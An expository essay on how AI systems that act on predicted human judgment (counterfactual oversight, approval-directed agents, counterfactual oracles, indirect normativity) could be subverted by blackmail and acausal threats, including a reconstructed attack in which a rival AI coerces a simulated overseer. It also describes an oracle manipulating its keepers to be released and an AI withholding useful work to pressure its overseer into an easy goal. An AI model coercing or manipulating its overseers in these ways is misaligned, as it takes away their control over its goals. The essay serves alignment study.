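# Blackmail and acausal manipulation of AI systems that predict their overseers

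## AI systems that act on a predicted human judgment

Some proposed AI systems decide what to do by predicting what a particular person would say about it. For example, an AI that trades assets might estimate before each purchase whether its overseer, the person whose judgment it has to follow, would object, and buy only if she probably would not. The AI almost never asks her, which makes it fast and easy to supervise. But anyone who can change what the AI expects her to say can change what it buys, and one way to do that is blackmail. If the AI foresees that a rival would ruin the overseer unless she allowed a certain purchase, it may predict that she would allow it, and buy. The overseer never hears from the rival, who may never have sent a threat.

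The asset trader is an example that Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), used in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI. A simple rule, such as buying any asset whose price is expected to be higher tomorrow than today, will sometimes misfire in ways its programmer never listed. For example, the asset might be frozen, or buying it might be illegal or unethical. A human reviewer would catch many of these cases, but human time is expensive, and a machine can make decisions much faster than a person can check them.

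### The biased coin

In Christiano's proposal, counterfactual oversight, the system flips a biased coin each time it needs human feedback. The coin comes up heads with a small probability, 0.001% in his example. On heads, the system gives a human the relevant context and collects her feedback, which can arrive long after the decision. On tails, it consults nobody. In both cases, it acts on its prediction of the feedback she would give if the coin came up heads. So even a real consultation doesn't influence the decision it is about, but it gives the predictor something concrete to predict and a data point to learn from.

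At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day would consult its overseer about ten times. She can spend hours on a decision that took the system a second. A committee could also fill this role, and Christiano even imagines a whole democracy doing so.

If the predictor cannot foresee the coin, it can answer a counterfactual question without reasoning about a world that never happened. The decisions on which the coin lands heads are then a representative sample of all the decisions, so "what would she have said about this trade?" has the same answer as "given heads, what will she say about this trade?" Answering the second question takes only an ordinary conditional prediction, which any useful predictor has to be able to make. If the coin were foreseeable, for example because it landed heads only on quiet trading days, the two questions would no longer be equivalent. The predictor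 would learn her views about quiet days, and nothing would correct its guesses about other days.

In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes the scheme as ordinary supervised learning (training on examples that people have labelled) in which people label a random subset of the live decisions and the system keeps learning from them. The random selection happens after the system has decided, so any decision may become a training example. As long as the system can't predict the selection, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases it handles alone, so good behaviour on the training cases implies good behaviour on the rest. Christiano expected methods that need less human labour to be good enough in most applications. He described one to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, in which people review the decisions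 where feedback would be most informative, such as a phone's first attempt to interrupt a call with a calendar alert. This saves labour but gives up the simple guarantee that random selection provides.

The guarantee ties the prediction to what the overseer would answer, but doesn't ensure that her answer is good. Christiano wrote on Arbital that, with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from the predictor or from something that would also have gone wrong under real human oversight. Giving in to blackmail is a failure of the second kind. Wherever the overseer would give in, an accurate predictor will reproduce that answer, including in the 99,999 of every 100,000 decisions on which nobody consults her.

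### What the AI predicts

The trading example is vague about what the system predicts. An approval-directed agent predicts a rating. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes a human overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur contains a system that can answer questions in plain language, he could ask it, for each action, what rating from 0 to 1 Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Hugh does not need to be present. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* defines an action's rating as what Hugh would say if Arthur asked him about the action instead of taking it, and allows Hugh to consult Arthur before he replies. This lets a fairly weak human oversee a somewhat smarter machine.

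Arthur's decisions depend on how Hugh assigns ratings. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur drives, because driving is 99% likely to be the best action. Christiano advises Hugh to mark down risky behaviour, or to give a very bad rating to driving onto a bridge that collapses. This is sensible, but it also means that a small chance of something terrible can swing the expected rating, and a blackmailer can threaten Arthur with such a chance.

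Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, uses "approval-directed" for an agent whose goal is to maximize the score it receives from an overseer. Christiano wanted Arthur to act on a forecast of Hugh's judgment without trying to manipulate that judgment. The two definitions differ only slightly, but an agent that pursues the score itself may have reason to manipulate the overseer who gives it.

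An imitator predicts the human's own action and performs it. Under counterfactual oversight, the rare consultation then has to look different, and Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* gives one version. Arthur outputs an action. On the occasions when a human steps in, the system pauses before carrying the action out, and Hugh studies the situation without seeing what Arthur chose. Hugh then produces an action of his own. A third party, an AI evaluator named Eva, receives both and guesses which is whose. She gains a point and Arthur loses one if she is right, and the payoffs reverse if she is wrong, so Arthur does best by choosing what Hugh would plausibly have chosen. (Hugh also tries to act in a way that Arthur can copy, which is the "halfway" of the title.)

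Imitation is a common design. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. Researchers disagree about whether imitation becomes dangerous when the imitator is very capable. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines and rejects six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including one of Christiano's.

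The most ambitious design, indirect normativity, defines the AI's goal as whatever a person would conclude after an idealized process of reflection. Christiano (2012) tried to specify this goal precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*.

An approval-directed agent like Arthur will comply with a blackmailer if it considers complying and predicts that Hugh would rate that above refusing, but an imitator will comply only if it predicts that Hugh would think of complying and do it himself.

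### Counterfactual oracles

A closely related design addresses the risk of the AI manipulating people, whereas the blackmail described above involves outsiders manipulating the AI. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. If people act on its answers and it is rewarded for answers that come true, it has an incentive to give self-fulfilling answers, or even answers that persuade its keepers to release it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) removes this incentive with an "erasure event." With some small probability, nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle on its accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with zero reward, and people then read its answer.

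In symbols, let $F$ be the quantity in question, $o$ the oracle's answer, and $I_E$ a variable that equals 1 if the erasure event $E$ happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when the oracle reports its honest expectation, for instance $-(F-o)^2$. Since only erased episodes pay anything, the best answer is $o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$: the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. The logic is the same as that of Christiano's coin.

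Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a toy problem, with a small neural network forecasting the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was erased before anyone saw it, company number $i$ earned $26 - i$. When the forecast was published, the company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. So a company that would have made 6 without a published forecast made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and a self-fulfilling forecast would have been 10.5. The network learned to predict what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast. Its error went to zero on erased episodes but not on published ones, as the design intends. The experiment illustrates the definition, but a network with one hidden layer is too simple to attempt manipulation. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasure happens only inside the model the AI plans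 with, so nobody has to discard real answers.

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI alignment, described counterfactual oversight as a counterfactual oracle that is asked what a human would tell the system to do. He also thought that Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim to have designs "both safe and useful" was wrong or misleading, because several problems remain. Erasure removes the oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers, but it doesn't stop an outsider from interfering with what happens in the erased episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument also assumes that nobody can manipulate the automatic scoring.

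### Threats without messages

A threat here is a conditional plan to harm someone (the target) unless they comply, which the threatener makes because he expects the target to respond. For example, a rival is making a threat when he plans to burn down a trader's warehouse only if the trader refuses to buy his worthless bonds, and wouldn't bother if he thought the trader would never give in. If he would burn it down whatever the trader did, he would be dangerous but wouldn't be threatening anyone. "Blackmail" and "extortion" are used here as synonyms for "threat".

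A threatener ordinarily has to tell the target about the threat. In "acausal" dealings, each party instead acts on a prediction of the other, without communicating. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, explains this with a friendlier example. Two people in separate rooms must each choose whether to cooperate, and each has a perfect model of the other's brain. Each can use the model to check what the other will do and can strike a bargain with it, so both can cooperate although no information has left either room. The term is a bit misleading, since everything in the story has ordinary causes and only a causal path from one party to the other is missing.

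A threat can have the same structure as the bargain. The AI predicts that some party would punish a refusal, that party predicts how the AI will respond to its own prediction, and neither has to communicate with the other. This requires an AI that can model the other party fairly well. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* argues that an agent is safe from threats by remote, very powerful AIs to the extent that it cannot model them.

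### Where a threatener can apply pressure

The most direct target for blackmail is the human whom the AI predicts, as in the examples of the rival and the asset trader, where the AI makes no mistake. Christiano argues on Arbital that these designs are robust because even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of an action that kills them. That is a good answer to worries about crude misreadings, but it has little force against blackmail, which works on a human whom the AI has read correctly. In the same discussion, Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, that a predictor might model the human as maximizing some learned notion of utility, and so give the predicted human values or a decision theory that the real one doesn't have. Christiano thought this would be an obviously bad prediction. If Yudkowsky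 is right, though, the predicted overseer might be much more or much less likely than the real one to give in to a threat.

A threatener can also target the AI's belief about its own situation instead of targeting the human. Many designs refer to whoever is behind the AI's inputs, such as the programmers typing at its keyboard. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a scenario in which a powerful AI elsewhere runs many simulations of systems that the local AI cannot tell apart from itself. The local AI concludes that it is probably in one of these simulations, and that the "programmers" it should obey are probably whatever the simulator has put there. Even a perfect model of the real overseer may then have no effect on what the AI does.

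Finally, an attacker can target the experience from which the AI learns. Someone who reliably punishes a learning system whenever it fails to do what he wants can train it to comply without stating a threat. This is ordinary causal influence when the punishments really happen, but if the system can predict them, they may not need to happen. One problem Wei Dai lists is that an oracle might predict that a hostile agent, such as an unaligned AI or an unfriendly government, will gain control of its training signal, and might therefore start giving answers that serve that agent now. Counterfactual oversight concentrates this risk because only the rare consultations count as feedback, so whoever controls them controls the standard for all the other decisions.

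These attacks may exploit a weakness of rational agents in general, or only of designs that put minds in strange situations. If any agent that foresees harm and wants to avoid it is open to threats, a better oversight scheme would not help much. But a sensible agent might refuse threats, and would then seldom face them because threateners could foresee the refusal. In that case, the problem would come from asking what a person would say in circumstances that no person has ever been in. Christiano raised a version of this concern about approval-directed agents. Thinking for a very long time, or finding himself inside a thought experiment, might change what a person cares about or convince him that he is living in a simulation. Christiano considered the problem particularly severe for indirect normativity, which relies on an outlandish process of reflection, and much milder for an overseer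 like Hugh, who spends a few hours at his own desk under normal conditions.

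## When a threat pays, and why it need not be sent

Nobody has a reason to blackmail an AI such as Arthur, or the person it predicts, unless he expects to gain by it. Suppose that complying with a threat costs the target an amount $c$ and earns the threatener $g$, and that carrying out the threat costs the target $h$ and the threatener $k$. Compared with a world in which nobody makes a threat, the outcomes are:

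| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| The target complies | $-c$ | $+g$ |
| The target refuses and the threatener punishes | $-h$ | $-k$ |
| The target refuses and the threatener does nothing | $0$ | $0$ |

The harm $h$ has to be larger than $c$, since otherwise the target would rather take the punishment than comply. The threatener first decides whether to make the threat. The target then complies or refuses, and if the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat.

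### Why the threatener has to bind himself

Once the target has refused, punishing her costs the threatener $k$ and gets him nothing. If he cares only about the payoffs in the table, he won't do it, and a target who realizes this can safely refuse. Shavell and Spier (2002) found in *Threats Without Binding Commitment* that a threat that is costly to carry out extracts no money if the threatener cannot commit himself. They also found that a threat he would profit from carrying out is believable, but that in a game with a fixed number of rounds the victim still pays nothing and he goes ahead, because he cannot commit to holding back after a payment. If the game can go on forever, the victim may pay again and again, and the threatener holds back because he expects further payments.

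The economist Thomas Schelling had already described the way out. The threatener has no incentive to carry out a costly threat before or after the event, Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed, but he does have an incentive to bind himself to it, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. He might stake his reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent whose salary depends on following through. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, added less respectable methods, such as leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, or appearing to be irrational. (Hitler, in Ellsberg's view, managed this by actually being irrational.)

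### The threshold

Now suppose the threatener has bound himself, so that punishment is certain to follow a refusal. If the target complies with probability $p$, the threatener's expected gain is

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,k,$$

which is positive exactly when

$$p > \frac{k}{g+k}.$$

In an example from the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own 10,000 dollars, and every dollar matters equally to them. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her 500 dollars to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her 1,000. Here $g$ is 1,000 and $k$ is 500, so the threat pays if Bob's probability of complying is above $500/1{,}500$, or one third.

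The harm to Bob isn't part of Alice's threshold and matters to her only because it affects how likely he is to pay. Bob has his own threshold, which Ellsberg called the "critical risk." He loses less by paying if the chance that Alice would press the button after a refusal is greater than $c/h$, which is one in ten. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* works out the critical risk for a case where complying means a loss of 20 and the worst outcome a loss of 100, which gives one in five. It also retells Ellsberg's story of a New York bank teller who, in 1958, gave 3,420 dollars to a grey-haired woman with a glass of clear liquid and a note saying it was acid. For the threat to work, the teller only had to think it likely enough that the note was true.

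In a later chapter on randomized threats, Schelling (1980) contrasted threats with promises: a promise has to be kept if it works, whereas a threat has to be carried out, at a loss to the threatener, only if it fails. A threatener who is certain of success therefore loses nothing by threatening far more harm than he needs to. One who is less certain can scale the threat down by committing to carry it out only with some probability. For example, Alice could bind herself to press the button with a probability just above one in ten if Bob refuses. Bob would still do better to pay, but a refusal would cost Alice only about 50 dollars on average, so the threat would be profitable if Bob's probability of complying were above about 5%. This assumes that the smaller threat is no more likely to fail than the larger one, which is reasonable if threats fail because messages get lost, but not if some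 targets are harder to frighten than others.

Bob can also make it more expensive for Alice to carry out her threat. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, he gets a button that destroys 2,000 dollars of Alice's money and 1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her 2,500 dollars, and her threshold rises from one third to about 71%. Reputation also changes the numbers. Paying may cost Bob more than 1,000 dollars if it attracts other blackmailers. Alice may gain a useful reputation for ruthlessness or lose potential trading partners. The essay suggests, as a guess, that such effects usually hurt the threatener.

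### A predictable target

So far, $p$ has been Alice's guess about a stranger. If she can predict Bob, $p$ depends on his policy, the rule that determines what he does in each situation. If his policy is to pay whenever he would lose less by paying than by being punished, $p$ is 1, and Alice collects 1,000 dollars without ever pressing the button. If his policy is to refuse, $p$ is 0, and Alice doesn't make a threat because it would only lose her 500 dollars. Bob then keeps all his money, even though refusing would cost him everything if Alice had already bound herself. He doesn't have to refuse every time, because if Alice knows that he pays at random 30% of the time, her threat still loses money on average.

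An AI that acts on its prediction of a human's judgment may be especially easy to predict in this way. Its policy on threats is roughly its overseer's, so someone who knows her well can estimate $p$ without seeing the AI's code. In the earlier asset trader example, the rival with worthless bonds would mainly need to know how the overseer reacts to threats against her warehouse.

Being predictable doesn't necessarily favour the target, however. If both parties can read each other's source code, the threatener might give up because he sees that the target will refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds it just as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to the threat, and that the target foresees this and gives in. Whether a rational target would refuse or give in is a separate dispute.

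### Prediction in place of a message

Ordinarily, a threat has to reach its target. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home, as Schelling noted, and someone who can't receive messages may deter the threat altogether. (She has to become unreachable before the threatener commits himself. Leaving town when the messenger is already on the way does no good.)

Now suppose Bob can also predict Alice. He works out that she has the button, wants 1,000 dollars, and has bound herself to press the button unless he pays. So he pays, even though she never sent him a message. Alice bound herself because she predicted that he would work this out and pay. An AI in Bob's position can't protect itself by refusing to read messages, because it learns the terms of the threat from its own predictions.

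An unsent threat requires much more than an ordinary one, because each party has to model the other well enough for it to work. Alice has to be confident that Bob's probability of paying is above one third, and Bob has to put the chance of punishment above one tenth. Neither needs a near-perfect model. Bob's threshold also falls as the harm grows. If the same demand came with a threat of a million dollars' worth of damage, a one-in-a-thousand chance of punishment would be enough to move him. But without a letter, he also has to work out what Alice wants. If he can only vaguely imagine blackmailers, he can just as easily imagine one who would punish him for paying, and the two possibilities may cancel out.

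For Alice to be making a threat, her conduct must also depend on Bob's policy. Christiano contrasts a threatener with rain in the discussion of *Implicit extortion*, his essay on threats against learning systems. Rain doesn't depend on whether anyone would respond to it by carrying an umbrella. Alice must also be able to tell whether Bob has complied, or predict whether he will.

The commitment is a particular difficulty here because Alice would prefer Bob to believe that she has bound herself without her having to do it, since she would then never risk the 500 dollars. Bob will know that she has not bound herself if he predicts her accurately, and if he predicts her badly, he has little reason to think that she, of all the blackmailers he could imagine, is the one who is committed.

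Finally, Alice has to gain from what Bob does. This is easy if he can send her money, but a threatener with no physical connection to the target can't collect a payment. Such a threatener has to care about something that happens where the target is, such as which goals a distant AI pursues. The threat also has to earn back the cost of prediction. If modelling Bob costs Alice $m$ before she decides whether to threaten him, her threshold becomes $(k+m)/(g+k)$. If $m$ is 100 dollars, the threshold rises from one third to 40%. A detailed model of another mind could cost far more than that, and far more than a letter. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an agent that reasons acausally may see a further risk, because if other agents decide in similar ways, its own decision to extort makes it more likely that others will extort it.

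### Threat or trade

All of this assumes that a threat differs from an ordinary offer. A shopkeeper who charges 5 dollars for a hamburger also proposes to do something the customer won't like, which is to keep the hamburger, unless she pays. Christiano distinguishes the two by how other people's expectations affect you. You are worse off if they expect you to pay extorters and better off if they expect you to pay trading partners.

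Some sceptics doubt that blackmail is really distinct from bargaining. One commenter on *Implicit extortion* objected that people pay only when they expect to be better off than if they had refused. On this view, "blackmail" is a name for bargaining that feels very unfair, and the remedy is to learn to bargain well and to avoid stronger opponents until then.

The hamburger is an easy case for both views. Suppose it is worth 8 dollars to the customer and costs 3 to make. At a price of 5, she gains 3 dollars and the shopkeeper gains 2. If he expected her never to pay, he wouldn't cook for her and she would gain nothing, so by Christiano's test this is a trade. A sceptic who treats it as bargaining over the total gain of 5 dollars would also say that both parties do reasonably well.

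The two views give different results for Alice and Bob. If "no deal" means that Alice presses the button, Bob stands to lose 10,000 dollars and Alice 500, so an agreement saves them 10,500 between them. Splitting that equally would have Bob pay Alice 4,750 dollars, which makes her demand for 1,000 look generous. But if "no deal" means that Alice never approached Bob, any payment leaves him worse off. Christiano's test uses this second baseline, because Alice would have left Bob alone if she had expected him to refuse. So the sceptics are right that the payoffs on offer don't distinguish a threat from a trade, which instead depends on what would have happened if the party making the offer had expected a refusal.

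That can be hard to establish. The same commenter asked about someone who says he will put a lock on your storage unit unless you pay him 60 dollars. If he is a stranger, he is making a threat, since he bought the padlock only because he expected you to pay. If he is the landlord and the 60 dollars is the rent, he is enforcing a trade, since you have the unit only because he expected you to pay.

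Another of the commenter's cases is a customer whose latte might be made with less care if she doesn't tip. Suppose a careful latte is worth 2 dollars more to her than a careless one, and the tip is 1 dollar. If the barista is careless by default and careful only for tippers, a known tipper comes out 1 dollar ahead of a known non-tipper, so tipping is a trade. If he is instead careful by default and spoils a customer's coffee only when he hopes to train her to tip, he has no reason to spoil the coffee of someone he knows will never tip. She gets the careful latte without tipping and comes out 1 dollar ahead of the tipper. The prospect of a spoiled latte is then a threat, though a customer deciding whether to tip sees the same choice in both cases.

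*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests a different baseline, which is what each party would do if it were just maximizing its own utility. By that standard, a law that punishes people for walking past an emergency would count as extortion against an egoist, even though most people benefit from it. A threatener could also exploit this definition by changing what he wants. Suppose the rival with the worthless bonds trains himself to enjoy arson. He would now burn down the warehouse for his own pleasure, so paying him not to looks like a trade. Christiano's test still classes it as a threat if we apply it early enough, since the rival wouldn't have trained himself to enjoy arson if he had expected the trader to refuse. Christiano accepted that such counterfactuals are subtle and the line is somewhat blurry, but doubted that his argument depended on the details. An AI that only predicts the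 rival, and never hears from him, would have to work out for itself whether he liked arson before he became interested in what it buys.

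## Threats aimed at a human who exists only in the AI's model

The overseer in the asset-trading example is a real person, so a rival who wants to frighten her must be able to reach something she owns. Indirect normativity doesn't require a real overseer. In Christiano's 2012 formalization, the AI takes its goal from a person who exists only in a mathematical definition. This person may be easier to blackmail than the real overseer, even though nobody can contact her or damage her property.

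### The 2012 formalization

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "indirect normativity." Christiano didn't think his formalization of it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise specification of a goal that an AI could pursue without caveats and without obviously terrible results.

The construction starts with a model of the brain of one human, here called Helen. The designers observe how the real Helen responds to what she sees and hears, and define her model as the simplest one that fits these observations. Bostrom calls this the "crypt," a name that Christiano found unflattering. Minds may be fragile, so that a slightly wrong model would behave nothing like Helen. Christiano thought this would make her easier to specify, because if small errors lead to bad predictions, observations of the real Helen will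 quickly rule out the wrong models.

The definition then puts the modelled Helen in a simulated environment, gives her a powerful computer, and lets her think. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay that criticizes the proposal, she spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good, and the AI's utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes) is whatever she comes up with. The essay compares this to letting $n$ be the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which defines one number even though nobody could ever count up to it.

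The AI doesn't have to run the program either, because it can reason about what Helen would probably write, much as we can be fairly sure that she wouldn't ask for human extinction. So the designers could, in principle, give this goal to an AI that starts out on weak hardware and improves itself. But if reasoning weren't enough, the AI might use up a large part of the universe to compute the answer.

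Informally, Helen writes a goal and the AI adopts it. More precisely, the program may output a number instead of a function, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible. A fixed program has a fixed output, and the AI can affect it only because Helen's instructions can refer to the AI. For example, she could write a program that simulates the history of the universe, finds the part that contains the AI, and scores from 0 to 1 how well people's lives go there. The score then depends on what the AI does.

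### An argument withheld

In July 2013, a member of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, announced a new argument against Christiano's proposal but declined to say what it was, because it drew on "basilisks," a subject the forum banned. The poster asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, to reconsider the ban. The poster had discussed the argument with Christiano and reported that he agreed it was serious. Readers who understood both the proposal and basilisks could supposedly work out the argument in about five minutes, because there was only one obvious way to combine the two.

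The ban began with Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user named Roko posted on the forum in 2010. Roko imagined a powerful future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. The AI would do this so that people who foresaw the punishment would help. The name refers to a mythical creature whose glance kills, because the threat can only affect people who think about it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years.

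Roko's basilisk is an unsent threat, and it is weak against ordinary people. The AI would need to have committed itself to carrying out the threat, and hardly anyone can model a future AI well enough to tell whether it would make that commitment. One participant in the 2013 discussion had talked several people out of worrying about the basilisk, but still hoped that nobody would build an AI whose design seemed to have this problem.

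The post never gave the argument, but the poster came close to doing so in a later exchange. A commenter asked whether the argument would also apply if a team of researchers, running as brain emulations, replaced Helen. The poster thought it would. The team would know that they were in a simulation and that a powerful AI existed, and the poster agreed that the problem would go away if they could resist all blackmail. So the argument was about blackmailing the people inside the definition. The details below are a reconstruction from that remark and from the design.

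### Blackmailing Helen

Suppose that a second AI exists, or may one day exist, and wants there to be as much steel as possible. This steelmaker has plenty of computing power and knows how the designers defined Helen. Helen knows her job, since she could hardly write a goal for a powerful AI without knowing that one might exist. At some point in her centuries of reflection, she wonders who else might care about what she writes.

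Using her computer, Helen works out that the steelmaker might actually simulate her, with the same brain model, environment and centuries of thought as in the definition, up to the moment she hands in her goal. The definition stops there, so the steelmaker can continue the simulation however it likes. If she has written anything other than "make steel," it will torture her. Helen can't tell whether she is in such a simulation, because it is identical to the definition until she hands in her goal. She decides that a universe full of steel is better than torture and writes "make steel." The AI that the designers built correctly predicts this and starts making steel.

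That AI makes no mistake at any step. It works out what Helen would write, as its designers intended. The steelmaker hasn't threatened the AI itself, which might be very good at refusing such threats.

What Helen writes is a fact about the definition, like the number of primes below some limit. Running her can reveal this fact but not change it, so the steelmaker doesn't have to make the AI's prediction of her come true, for example by running her until she gives in. The steelmaker controls only its own conduct, which Helen is trying to predict. To make her prediction true, it has to be an AI that really would run her and punish her if she wrote something else.

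If Helen gives in, nobody has to run her. The steelmaker can work out her answer by reasoning about her, as the other AI does, and there is then nothing to punish. So Helen gives in to protect herself from a simulation that never takes place. This can happen because the definition of Helen determines how she reasons even if nobody runs it. If the modelled Helen thinks "I seem to be here, so somebody must be running me," she will write the same thing whether or not she is right.

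The threat has to be carried out only if Helen refuses. Someone would then have to run her, but punishing her at that point wouldn't produce any steel. So the steelmaker, like Alice with her button, has to have committed beforehand to punishing a refusal, and Helen has to be able to see that it has. It could also threaten something else she values, such as other people within its reach. It would then need hostages, but it wouldn't need to run Helen.

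### Why the design makes this easier

Bob can only vaguely imagine possible blackmailers, so their threats may cancel each other out. But Helen has centuries to think and a powerful computer, so she might be able to work out which blackmailers are likely to exist and which would carry out their threats. If a rival AI wanted aluminium and would torture her for choosing steel, she might give in to the worse of the two threats or look for a compromise between them, and neither would help people.

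The steelmaker also knows its target unusually well. The asset trader's rival has to guess how she would react, and people's moods change. Helen is defined exactly, so anyone with the definition can study what she would do as closely as their computers allow. The precision that made Christiano's proposal an advance over vaguer ones therefore helps the threatener too. An AI on Earth might get the definition by reading the designers' files. A distant one would have to work out from scratch that someone like Helen exists in someone's definition, which would be much harder and might well take more effort than the threat is worth.

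The potential gain is very large, however, because whoever controls what Helen writes controls everything the AI later does. Suppose the steelmaker values this control a million times as much as the resources needed to run her and punish her. By the formula $k/(g+k)$, the threat is worthwhile if her probability of giving in is higher than about one in a million. Helen therefore has to refuse far more reliably than Bob in the earlier example, who could pay 30% of the time without making it worthwhile for Alice to threaten him.

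The attack depends on several assumptions that might be false. There may be no steelmaker with the necessary computing power, or it may be unable to make a commitment that Helen could verify from inside her simulated room. Some participants in the 2013 discussion thought the argument too speculative to be the biggest problem with Christiano's proposal. But the designers can't rule the attack out by watching for it, because a successful attack leaves no trace except the goal the AI ends up with.

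### Could she refuse?

The commenter who asked about the team of emulated researchers didn't see how blackmail could be a natural problem for them. The researchers could notice any difficulty that people can notice today, and they would have a lot of time to deal with it. They could avoid bargaining before they were ready or using tools they poorly understood. So the only fatal problems would be ones that nobody can solve. The commenter was more worried that the designers would give the AI itself a bad decision theory, so that it lost a bargain of its own and abandoned the team's goal.

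Refusing has an advantage here that it lacks in ordinary blackmail, where a victim who becomes unreachable after the threat is sent has acted too late. The steelmaker learns about Helen from her definition, which contains every decision she would make. If she would decide in her second century to ignore all threats, and would stick to it, the steelmaker can foresee this before committing to anything. She could also decide never to use her computer to model possible blackmailers.

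Helen has to keep this up, though. Suppose that each decade she has a 1% chance of losing her nerve and handing in the steelmaker's goal. The chance that she does so within five hundred years is about 40%. A team might do better than one person because its members can steady each other, but it might do worse if the threat only has to frighten whoever types in the answer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* criticizes the proposal for replacing the question of what is right and wrong with the question of how long to run the simulation, about which nobody has useful intuitions. The essay doesn't discuss blackmail, but blackmail is one reason the length matters, because a longer run gives Helen more time to frighten herself as well as more time to become wise.

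The same essay asks whether the designers should let the modelled brain get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and muddles their thinking, but the capacity to suffer seems to underlie their sympathy for others. Similarly, a Helen who couldn't feel pain would have less to fear from torture, but she might also care less about everyone else's pain, which is a bad trait in someone choosing a goal for a powerful AI. If she still cared about other people, the steelmaker could threaten them instead.

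Helen could also finish early. Christiano recommended using a modeled human like her to define values indirectly, with an instruction such as "do whatever people want" and advice to ask them when the time comes. She might write that in her first week, long before she had thought much about steelmakers. The AI would then look to real people for its goal, so a threatener would have to influence them instead.

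Everyone in the discussion, including the poster, agreed that a team able to resist all blackmail would solve the problem, but nobody showed that humans could do this. Yudkowsky replied that blackmail could let a remote attacker take over any AI that lacked a "no-blackmail equilibrium," whether or not its goal was indirect. But giving the AI a better decision theory would not be enough to protect Helen, because she is the one who has to refuse the blackmail.

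### An easy goal

The AI waiting for Helen's answer may have its own reasons to influence what she says. When Christiano's proposal first came up on the forum, one commenter worried that the AI would use "acausal control" to make the hypothetical human write down a goal easy to satisfy. The commenter later decided that this was a fairly strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

Suppose Helen is inclined to write a careful goal that accounts for people's freedom, friendships and many other things. This goal is hard to satisfy, and the AI expects to score only 0.6 on it. If she asked instead for everyone to be comfortably asleep, the AI could score 1. An AI that only wants a high score would prefer the second goal. It can't edit the definition to change what she writes, but Helen may be predicting how the AI will behave. So it might adopt a policy of doing nothing useful, and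 scoring 0, unless she chooses sleep. If Helen foresees this, she may decide that putting everyone to sleep is better than getting no help at all.

This is a threat in the same sense as the steelmaker's, because the AI would have pursued the careful goal if it had expected her to ignore the policy. The AI's score rises by 0.4 if she gives in and falls by 0.6 if she refuses, so the threat raises its expected score if she is more than 60% likely to give in. The AI has more to lose than the steelmaker, because it will have to live with whatever goal she writes.

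The answer on the forum was that the AI doesn't control Helen's program if the program doesn't respond to it. The program should take no input, output its result blindly, and avoid running a copy of the AI. This reverses the usual problem of keeping an AI in a box, because the program has to keep the AI out. The AI is supposed to influence the final score, which gives it a reason to do good work, but it shouldn't influence the people who decide how to calculate that score.

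However, Helen may later want to blur this line. Knowing what the AI would do with each of two goals would help her choose between them, and the obvious way to find out is to simulate part of the AI. Some commenters thought that she might do this safely once she understood enough theory. Until then, keeping the AI out depends on her self-restraint as well as on the program's design. Cutting off all input would prevent the AI from sending her messages, but it would not stop her from thinking about the AI, or about steelmakers.

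### The 2021 definition

Christiano returned to indirect normativity in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows. The new definition starts with a person in the real world, rather than in a simulated room, who has an AI to protect her. She delegates to a person in a possible future, who can delegate to someone in a further future, and so on. The AI's utility depends on what the people in this chain would say they wanted.

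When a reader asked what was wrong with the 2012 version, Christiano's main concern was that an AI might be able to acquire power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The new version requires answers that should be easier to produce, because they combine predictions about people, which the AI should be good at, with predictions about the future, which any power-seeking AI would need to make anyway. The answers also avoid mathematical facts that are much too complicated for humans to derive directly, which realistic methods for eliciting an AI's knowledge might fail to elicit.

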